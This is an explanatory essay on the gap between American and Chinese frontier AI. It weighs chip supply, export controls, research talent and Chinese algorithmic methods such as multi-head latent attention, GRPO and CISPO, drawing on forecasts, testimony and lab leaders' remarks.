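# Chinese AI researchers and the US–China capability gap

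## People, chips and the gap between American and Chinese AI

The most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in the United States, and the best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Chinese universities train more of the world's top AI researchers than any other country's universities, but American companies own far more of the advanced chips that AI depends on. Analysts disagree about whether good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and about whether China's supply of researchers makes it likely to catch up quickly.

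### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Building one takes four main inputs: compute, data, algorithms and people. Compute is the processing power, in practice advanced AI chips, that a company uses to train models, run them for customers and test research ideas. Data means the text, code, images and worked problems used in training. Algorithms are the methods that determine how the parts of the model connect and how training adjusts them. Better methods let the same compute produce a more capable model, an improvement known as algorithmic progress.

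People matter mostly through the other three items on this list. Suppose a researcher has an idea for letting a model refer back to earlier parts of a long text with less computation. She trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, she repeats the test at larger sizes, since plenty of ideas that work in a small model stop working in a big one. Only changes that still help go into the final training run, and every step uses chips. Engineers build the system that spreads a single training run over tens of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, chips at that scale sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Good engineering reduces this idle time and so gets more computation out of the same hardware.

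Some of this work saves a great deal of compute. The analyst Kyle Chan gave Chinese examples in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026. DeepSeek designed a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot AI built a different variant that handles texts of up to a million tokens (word fragments) with much less compute and memory.

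But finding such savings also takes compute. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer Anthropic, argues that a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter limits on their chip supply, so its views on this subject call for some caution. On this point, though, a Chinese competitor agrees. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank), has said that money was never the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were.

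China looks strong on the remaining inputs. It produces more science and engineering PhDs than the United States, generates several times as much electricity and has the same access to public internet data, according to Adamson, Khan and colleagues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. McGuire goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and rates China equal or ahead in research talent, algorithms and everything else except computing power, where nobody in this debate disputes the American lead in chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts McGuire's claim about algorithms and thinks the United States is probably ahead there too, if anyone is.

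### What a lag in months means

Test scores are a poor measure of the gap, because five points can mean a lot on one test and almost nothing on another. Analysts therefore convert the difference into time. They take the best Chinese model's score, look up when an American model first reached it, and count the months in between. In an October 2026 example from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber capabilities. (GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it; the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private.) Overall, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the gap at six to nine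 months.

A lag of eight months means that China has today what the Americans had eight months ago. It does not mean that China will catch up in eight months, because the Americans keep advancing. If both sides progress equally fast, the lag stays at eight months. If the whole field speeds up, the difference in ability grows even at a constant lag, because eight months then brings more progress than before.

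### The size of the chip gap

Chips differ so much in power that counting them is misleading. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, needed to do as many calculations per second. By this measure, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to infer that the site holds about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere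 from 3% to 12%. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

In early August 2024, the world's largest AI data center, a Google site, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. China's Horinger site reached that size in August 2026, going by the construction timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. So China's big sites are roughly two years behind, while its models are only months behind. Much of the argument over Chinese talent is about how to explain that difference.

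The gap is wider in new production. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites an analysis by which Huawei would produce just 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures match McGuire's generous case, which assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His middle case assumes half as many chips, and the share drops to 1% by 2027. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate uses a different method but is close to McGuire's generous case for 2026. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Since Nvidia's are about seven times as powerful on paper, this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, a little under 4%. Huawei's share is no higher than 6% even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

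Google and Amazon also design chips, so Nvidia is only part of the American supply. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that puts Huawei at 1% to 2% of the US total in 2026.

These figures cover one company's output in one year, however, and Chinese firms also own many Nvidia chips. The newest estimate of national shares includes both. It comes from Epoch AI and was cited in a TIME essay, which Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarizes. The United States received roughly 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%. The ratio of the American share to the Chinese share is about seven to one, the same ratio Wang gives. Parrack (2026) gives nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research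 organization Forethought. The AI Futures Project estimated shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China in 2024, but the estimates may not count the same chips, so the difference is not good evidence that China's share fell.

The compute gap between rival American and Chinese labs is smaller than the gap between the national totals, because no single lab has all of its country's chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and much of the world's compute is used for work other than that of the top labs. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. The American advantage therefore ranges from 3.5-fold (one leading lab against another) to 50-fold or more (American chip production in 2026 against Huawei's), and anyone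 arguing about whether talent can offset "the chip gap" needs to specify which gap they mean. For predicting who will train the better model next year, the lab-to-lab figure is probably both the most relevant and the least certain.

Some figures for China are much higher. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46% (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, Global Times), but his figures appear to cover computing of every kind. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has more than two-fifths of America's data center capacity but only about a seventh of its AI compute, which means it is much shorter of chips than of data centers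 to house them.

### What export controls do

The chip shortage is largely the result of US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In October 2022, the United States banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. The controls also bar Chinese designers from having their advanced AI chips made abroad, for instance by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

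AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States added this memory to its export controls in December 2024, and Epoch AI considers its supply the tightest current limit on Huawei's chip production. Part of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

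The controls have holes, some of them deliberate. As of December 2025, Chinese companies could use cloud services to rent American chips they weren't allowed to own, and they could buy the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip. That month the Trump administration announced that it would also approve the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. McGuire projected that if China received three million H200s in 2026, they would give it more compute than its own factories could otherwise supply until 2028 or 2029. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected the decision to help Chinese firms offset their shortfall in the short term. Trade data are also consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese compute,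 China's real share is probably somewhat above 10%.

Foreign chips are worth this trouble partly because the software needed to use Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them. A lab that has to train on Huawei's chips presumably needs more of its engineers' time to make up for not having Western ones.

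### Holding the gap and closing it

People in this debate often conflate two questions. One is whether Chinese talent offsets the chip shortage enough to keep the lag from growing. The other is whether talent closes the lag, and how fast.

Suppose that compute were all that mattered. American labs, with several times as much of it, would progress faster, and the lag would lengthen year by year. If it stays the same instead, something is compensating for the missing chips, and skilled researchers are an obvious candidate. To catch up, Chinese labs have to do more than compensate. They must progress faster than the American labs, and keep it up. If Chinese labs advance $r$ times as fast as American ones and start $L$ months behind, they draw level after

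$$T = \frac{L}{r-1}$$

months. Take a lag of eight months. Labs that advance 10% faster than the leaders need 80 months to close it, nearly seven years. At 25% faster they need 32 months, and only at double the speed do they close it in eight. The formula is crude, since it holds both speeds fixed, but it shows how much a "fast catch-up" demands. A steady lag of a few months is an achievement for labs with so few chips, and it is still no evidence that the lag will disappear.

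It is also not conclusive evidence that talent makes up for limited access to chips. Anthropic agrees that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, but also attributes their closeness to the frontier to evasion of chip controls and to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to acquire some of its abilities at low cost. The AI Futures Project adds that research secrets leak in every direction, through published papers and staff who change employers, which keeps all the big companies within a year or so of each other. If that is right, a follower would stay fairly close even with average researchers. Crediting talent therefore requires evidence that it contributes something beyond what copying and smuggled chips explain.

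### Three meanings of "Chinese researcher"

"Chinese AI researcher" can mean someone who was born in China, someone who went to university there, or someone who works there now. Many people fit all three descriptions, but many others do not. A woman who was born in Wuhan, took her first degree at Tsinghua University and now works for OpenAI is Chinese in the first two senses, and her work adds to the American lead. If she had gone to Berkeley for her first degree instead, only the first sense would apply.

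Birthplace is hard to find for thousands of people, so the main data use education as a stand-in. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, defines "Chinese-origin" researchers as those with an undergraduate degree from China. China accounts for 57% of these elite researchers by that definition. It accounts for 41% by place of work, compared with 34% for the United States. Both figures for China are correct, so people can make its position look stronger or weaker by choosing which one to cite.

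The best way to count Chinese researchers depends on the question. Those working in China, whatever their nationality, are the relevant group for judging what Chinese labs can do this year. The number educated in China is more useful for estimating how many new researchers the country can expect and how many people abroad might one day return. Birthplace or nationality matters mainly where governments act on it, through visas and security checks.

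Wang writes that Chinese researchers go to the United States for the salaries, the colleagues and access to much more compute. If so, China's chip shortage drives away some of the researchers who are supposed to make up for it.

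## The view that compute decides and talent cannot replace it

Some forecasters think the chip gap settles who leads in AI, however good China's researchers are. The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then surpass people at everything else. The leading companies in the scenario are the fictional OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The forecasters called it their best guess and put numbers on nearly everything so that people could later check who was right.

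### China in *AI 2027*

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, from smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent does impressive work with that compute but trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese leadership then starts to nationalize AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, where they share methods, data and compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The scenario's summary puts China's pooled chips at 10% of the world's AI compute, about as much as one top American lab has.

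Pooling doesn't close the gap. DeepCent's weaker models help less with research, so China falls behind in algorithms as well. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of OpenBrain's best model. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent moves at only half OpenBrain's pace by August, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It then has 10% of the world's compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together.

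The AI Futures Project later described the Chinese lag in *AI 2027* as three to six months, lasting through 2028 and never fully closing. In the scenario itself, the lag is six months in mid-2026 but only two in August 2027. Two months still represents a great deal of progress by then, because AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times as fast and DeepCent's 10 times as fast. Theft seems to account for much of the narrowing. The skill of DeepCent's human researchers hardly affects the outcome, and some readers objected to this.

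The scenario's compute figure of 12% for China in mid-2026 is close to Epoch AI's estimate that China received 10% of the AI computing capacity added up to June 2026. Wang puts the real lag at six to nine months, so it is probably no shorter than the fictional one.

### How a fivefold advantage becomes a twofold one

In *Why America Wins*, an essay answering its critics, the AI Futures Project expects the 2024 shares of advanced chips, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, to stay about the same through 2027, even if China smuggles as successfully as before and makes more chips at home. It tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Public reports indicated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. If American companies pay what Chinese companies would pay without the controls,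 these figures imply that China was buying a little under a sixth as much compute as America.

The forecast has China trailing by only a few months because the compute gap between the leading projects is smaller than the gap between the countries. Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips and didn't use all of them for AI. OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The forecasters assume that China puts two-thirds of its 15% share into a single project, while the leading American company grows to 15–20% and its rivals keep the rest of the American share. America's fivefold national advantage then shrinks to between 1.5-fold and twofold for the leading project.

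They consider these assumptions generous to China. The assumptions require China to pool its chips quickly and almost completely, while the United States pools hardly any and keeps enforcing its export rules badly. If any of them is wrong, the American lead in compute grows.

China doesn't appear to have pooled many of its researchers or chips so far. In the scenario, researchers begin to merge in mid-2026. In reality, Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026, announced a new private lab in Shanghai that August. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab*, the lab's investors include Tencent, two large venture capital firms and a fund financed by the city government. One new company doesn't rule out a later merger, but it disperses talent and probably chips too. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute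 of its Chinese counterpart, about double the ratio that the AI Futures Project expected under pooling. This is also consistent with China's chips remaining scattered.

### Why talent doesn't make up the difference

The AI Futures Project thinks that talent won't make up for China having fewer chips, even though China has four times America's population and graduates twice as many science and engineering PhDs. Good researchers could in principle close the gap with enough algorithmic progress, but the Project gives three reasons why China's won't: algorithmic secrets leak, America is probably ahead in algorithms anyway, and research itself needs compute.

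Labs can learn a lot about a rival's model by reading papers, hiring the rival's staff, and using the model itself. A new method from Hangzhou is therefore unlikely to stay a Chinese advantage for long, especially if the lab publishes a paper and releases the model for anyone to download. Once all labs have roughly the same methods, the lab with the most chips gets the most out of them.

This is a good argument against a large Chinese lead in algorithms. But the leaks also help China. If American labs became much better at keeping secrets while Chinese labs went on publishing, the leaks would mostly benefit America. The forecasters expect both countries to tighten security but doubt they can stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028. If a government isolated its researchers on a military base and took away their phones, many would quit.

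There is less evidence for the claim that America is ahead in algorithms, and most of it concerns R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. R1 was remarkably good for its price, but Western models from around the same time were probably better for theirs, and DeepSeek had many more chips than early reports suggested. R1 is also only one model, and it is now almost two years old. Prices also depend on hardware and profit margins, so a cheaper model doesn't necessarily have better algorithms.

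The forecasters say they aren't sure whether America or China has more talented people. They note that America recruits from the whole world, and give the example of Ilya Sutskever, a leading American AI researcher who was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and studied in Canada. For the sake of argument, they grant China a talent advantage of two to four times, but argue that even this would make little difference.

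Their reason is that experiments need chips. If a lab doubles its staff but not its compute, each researcher can run half as many experiments. The AI Futures Project had already modeled an extreme case to predict what happens once AI systems do the research. It imagined a talent pool 1,000 times larger, in which every member was as productive as the best human researchers. Progress became only 25 times faster. It concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" on this scale. However, the 25-fold speedup is a model's estimate, and nobody has observed anything like it.

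*AI 2027* makes the same assumption. In March 2027 OpenBrain gains a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, partly because extra programmers bring diminishing returns. But talent still matters in the scenario. By June, OpenBrain's AI systems do almost all the work, and human researchers mostly give high-level direction. If OpenBrain lost this small group and its judgment about what to try next, research would slow by 50%, even with the same chips and the same 250,000 AI workers. The argument about experiments therefore works well against sheer numbers of researchers, but less well against the possibility that one lab's best people choose better experiments than another's and waste fewer chips on bad ones.

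The AI Futures Project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor, which suggests that OpenAI considers compute more important. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a well-run company keeps adding both chips and staff until the last dollar spent on either brings the same benefit, however much it spends on each in total. OpenAI's budget is also a poor guide to how much a Chinese lab would gain from hiring a few more excellent researchers, because American export controls restrict the Chinese lab's access to the best chips but not OpenAI's.

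### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic comes to a similar conclusion in its May 2026 paper, *2028*. The paper grants that Chinese labs have "world-class talent", cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that none of these matters if a lab has too little compute. It adds that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough chips. It describes improvements in algorithms as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it".

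Suppose a model's ability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A lab with a quarter of its rival's chips can then train an equally good model if its methods are four times as efficient. In that sense, a multiplier can substitute for compute. Anthropic's conclusion follows only if the lab with more chips also ends up with methods at least about as good, either because it discovers more of them or because it copies the rest. Anthropic argues that this lab will discover more, since more chips allow more experiments. Anthropic expects the effect to grow as AI models do more of the research, because the lab with the best models and the most chips will then improve its methods fastest.

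Even so, Anthropic doesn't predict that America's compute alone will secure a large lead. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done neither. China still makes few chips, but its labs get their compute from abroad and are only a few months behind. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this rental loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

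This makes the compute view harder to test, because its supporters can attribute any steady lag to copying or uncounted chips. Such a lag is hard to count as evidence for either side unless somebody can measure the rented and smuggled chips.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit commercially from the tighter controls it asks for. The AI Futures Project also favors strict enforcement, although it says it would prefer an international agreement for both countries to stop racing.

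### What Chinese lab leaders say

People who run Chinese labs don't share Anthropic's interests, and some of them also think that compute holds China back. Several spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted in Beijing on January 10, 2026. The moderator asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, called this a "dangerous question" because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. When pressed for a number, he said 20%, which he called already very optimistic.

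Many English readers know the figure as "below 20 percent", which is how Liu quotes Lin in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes odds of less than 20% to the speakers in general. In the two published translations of the discussion, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Lin says 20% and no one else gives a number.

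Lin's main reason was compute. He thought America might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, well above the ratio of about seven to one in estimates of national shares. How labs use their chips may matter more than the total. Lin said OpenAI and others put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, while serving customers takes up most of what Chinese labs have.

In a hypothetical case, an American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese lab and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese lab has only a fifth of its own left for research. The American researchers then have almost nine times as much compute for experiments. That is close to the bottom of Lin's range, and it would explain why good researchers at a Chinese lab might feel much shorter of compute than the totals suggest.

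Lin thought having few chips had one advantage. It forces labs to design their algorithms and computing systems together to save resources, whereas labs with plenty of chips waste some of them. He hoped that Chinese companies might go further and design models and chips together, but he recalled missing a chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him what kind of model people would be using in three years, because a new chip takes that long to produce, and he told them he didn't even know whether he would still be working there.

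The other panelists supported the compute view less consistently. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned in his talk that the gap with America might be widening. He said Chinese developers release their models openly and feel good about it, while most American models are closed. But in the Geopolitechs translation, he calls brute-force scaling the dumbest way to raise the upper limit of intelligence, and he wanted labs to measure how much intelligence they gain for the resources they use.

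Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now chief AI scientist at Tencent, thought China's chances of leading were "quite high". The first condition he named was that China solve its problems with lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips. He thought a more important problem was that China has many talented people but too few who will bet on an unproven idea. If he is right, China would need more of these researchers as well as more chips.

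The press drew opposite conclusions from the summit. TechCentral ran a Reuters report under the headline "China is closing in on US tech lead despite constraints", while Semafor published *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Semafor also reported an analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, whose sale Washington had approved but Beijing had not yet. That is plausible, and lab leaders who want chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they would have no reason to lobby for chips that made little difference.

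Later comments from the industry support the same view. Liu quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, as saying that Chinese-made chips don't solve the problem because the labs can't get enough of them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Lin left Alibaba on March 4 and later that month published an essay on "agentic thinking", his idea of the next stage of AI. According to *今年最火90后* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, investors valued his new company at $2 billion in its first funding round, before it had a product, revenue or an official name. They were paying mostly for Lin and the people he might attract, so they at least think talent is worth a lot in a country short of chips.

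### If powerful AI arrives in the 2030s

The compute view depends on timing, as its supporters admit. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems start to speed up AI research so much that each advance accelerates the next. If that happens only in the 2030s, it agrees that China "will be in a strong position". By then China may be making large numbers of its own advanced chips. The forecasters expect this in the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly and extends them to more equipment and components. China's large supply of electricity would also matter more once it had enough chips to use it.

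They think that with poor enforcement America would have a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030. With strict enforcement it could have a strong lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or beyond.

When *AI 2027* was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that can do almost any mental work, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could replace the best human programmers. By their reasoning, China's chances improve the later such AI arrives.

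China's progress on chipmaking equipment is uncertain as well. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has manufactured commercially. The Reuters report in TechCentral describes a working Chinese prototype that had not yet produced usable chips and might not do so until 2030. Once China has enough chips, compute will hold its researchers back less, and a talent advantage that barely affects the AI Futures Project's calculation for 2027 could become important.

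## The view that China's researchers will close the gap

Some people expect China's researchers to close the gap by finding methods that need less compute to reach a given level of ability. A shortage of chips gives Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for such savings, and China has a very large supply of engineers, most of whom it now trains itself. On this view, export controls can delay Chinese labs but can't hold them back permanently.

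Suppose a Chinese lab has a quarter of an American lab's chips, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. In a year, the Chinese lab can train a model as capable as today's American model on the chips it already has. But by then the American lab will be using the better methods too. This gives good reason to think Chinese labs will eventually reach any fixed level of ability. For their research to close the gap, they would also have to find better methods than the Americans, and keep finding them faster than the Americans can copy them.

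### Who holds which part

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, comes closest to making the whole argument. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that most advances in AI had come from algorithms and not just from hardware. He asked how China's "army of AI researchers" could then not be its fundamental advantage. He said China had half of the world's AI researchers.

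Huang said that better transistors improve chips by about 25% a year, while good computer science can still make algorithms perform ten times better. For example, transistors improved by about 75% in the three years between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, but he said Blackwell is 50 times as good, mostly because of better design and software. This shows how much engineering can achieve, but a lab gets most of that gain by buying a Blackwell, and export controls are meant to stop Chinese labs from doing so. Huawei's engineers would have to make similar gains themselves.

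Huang also thinks China already has enough chips. He told Patel that electricity is so plentiful there that labs can connect large numbers of older chips and ignore the wasted power. He said that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute that is abundant in China. He later said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, far above the usual estimates of about seven to one. The two statements are compatible if labs only need to pass some threshold of compute, which seems to be what he means. He isn't predicting that China will overtake the United States, which he said several times is ahead and should stay ahead.

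His best-known remark sounds much stronger: he told the Financial Times in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race". The same day he told a reporter that China was "nanoseconds behind America", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). That report gives new American regulations and Chinese energy subsidies as the reasons for his forecast that China would win, so even that forecast didn't depend much on researchers.

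Huang has a commercial interest here, since he has called China a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it would be a mistake not to have China's researchers building on American technology. Patel argued instead that the researchers' skill makes it riskier to sell them chips, because compute is what makes good researchers productive. That seems right if the chips add to the total China has. Huang answers that Chinese labs can get Huawei's chips in large numbers and would otherwise use those. But he also said that Chinese labs buy Nvidia's chips because they're better, and lab leaders in China keep saying that they can't get enough compute.

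Huang's assurances about China's chip supply deserve particular caution. Members of Congress questioned him for nearly 12 hours on December 1, 2026. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he had once claimed to be certain that nobody was smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, but now mostly answered that he didn't know or didn't recall.

Other people who stress talent have less to gain from chip sales, and they claim less. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment study of NeurIPS authors, call competition over models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". They apply this only to models, and they follow Huang in treating energy, chips, infrastructure and applications as separate layers of AI, in which each country has different advantages. They don't predict that a lead in researchers will turn into a lead in models.

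In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution argue that discussion of DeepSeek's success focused on its data and computing power and neglected its researchers, nearly all of whom were educated or trained in China. They conclude that export controls and spending on compute won't be enough, and that America should compete harder for foreign researchers and improve its own science education. All of this could be true even if compute matters more than talent.

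The claim that China's supply of AI researchers no longer depends on American universities is mostly right. About three-fifths of leading researchers with a first degree from China continued their studies there, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which draws on data from The Economist. But a large minority studied elsewhere, and they may include many of those who brought home the most useful experience.

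### Does scarcity make engineers more efficient?

Huang told Patel that the best Chinese researchers come up with "extremely smart algorithms" because they have so little compute. He thinks the same thing happened to Nvidia. America is short of electricity, so Nvidia had to design chips that do as much as possible with each watt.

Recent Chinese models give this idea some support. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* describes how GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, saves compute on long texts. A small component called an indexer picks out the earlier words worth consulting, and the model ignores the rest. GLM-5.2 runs the indexer once for every four layers that use it and shares the result among them. At the maximum length of a million tokens, this reduces the compute per token by a factor of 2.9. The saving is presumably much smaller on the short texts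 most people send.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, reported a larger gain for its M4 model in December 2026. Its engineers redesigned everything from the model's architecture to the hardware. Only about 0.2% of the data now enters the calculations, and ordinary solid-state drives handle part of the workload. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports founder Yan Junjie's claim that these changes made M4 55 times as efficient overall as the company's system two months earlier. That earlier system may have been inefficient, and the figure doesn't show how M4 compares with American models. Yan also gave M4 a score of just 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, so the efficiency gain evidently didn't remove the shortage.

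It's also unclear that Chinese labs feel more pressure to economize than American ones. Patel pointed out that American labs also say compute holds them back. They have more of it, but they also have more uses for it, and a method that halves the cost of a calculation saves the most money for the lab that does the most calculations. Scarcity probably changes which savings engineers look for. A lab with weak chips and little fast memory will look for ways around those limits, while an American lab can buy better hardware and have its engineers work on something else.

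Export controls may also strengthen China's chipmakers. Milton Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls are creating the rival Washington fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers, and Huang agrees. But some of Mueller's evidence weakens this claim. He notes that Beijing has put $47 billion into a fund for domestic chipmaking and discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's products. The fund is the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. China would have tried to build its own chip industry anyway, though the controls have given its chipmakers customers they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

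### Copying and inventing

Chinese labs have produced methods that American companies have praised or adopted, which suggests that they don't stay close only by copying. If they did, the size of China's research workforce would hardly matter, and they could never get ahead that way.

One is multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeek-V2*. As a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. The record takes up a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. DeepSeek's method compresses the record into a much smaller set of numbers and recovers what the model needs from them. DeepSeek reported that V2 needed 93% less memory for this record than the company's previous model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, praised DeepSeek's innovations in managing this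 memory in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he was arguing for stricter controls and had little reason to flatter the company.

DeepSeek also changed how labs train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from a score for each attempt. The usual method needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good a score to expect. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues did away with the second model. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each answer with the others:

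$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average score is 0.25, and $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Nvidia used GRPO to train its largest Llama-Nemotron model in 2025. It also trained that model on answers from DeepSeek's R1, so distillation also goes from China to America.

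MiniMax supplied a third example in its 2025 paper *MiniMax-M1*. Reinforcement learning often reuses answers from a slightly older version of the model, and common methods discard tokens whose probability has since changed too much. MiniMax found that this threw away rare but important words such as "wait" and "however", where the model reconsiders. Its method, CISPO, keeps these words in training but limits their influence. Later that year, researchers at Meta and several universities compared methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and included CISPO in their recommended recipe.

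These cases show that Chinese labs do more than imitate, but it is unclear how much the leading American labs have borrowed from them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about their training. All three methods improve on earlier Western ones. GRPO, for instance, needs less computing power than the 2017 OpenAI method it is based on. This is consistent with the concern of Tencent's Yao Shunyu that too few people in China will bet on an unproven idea.

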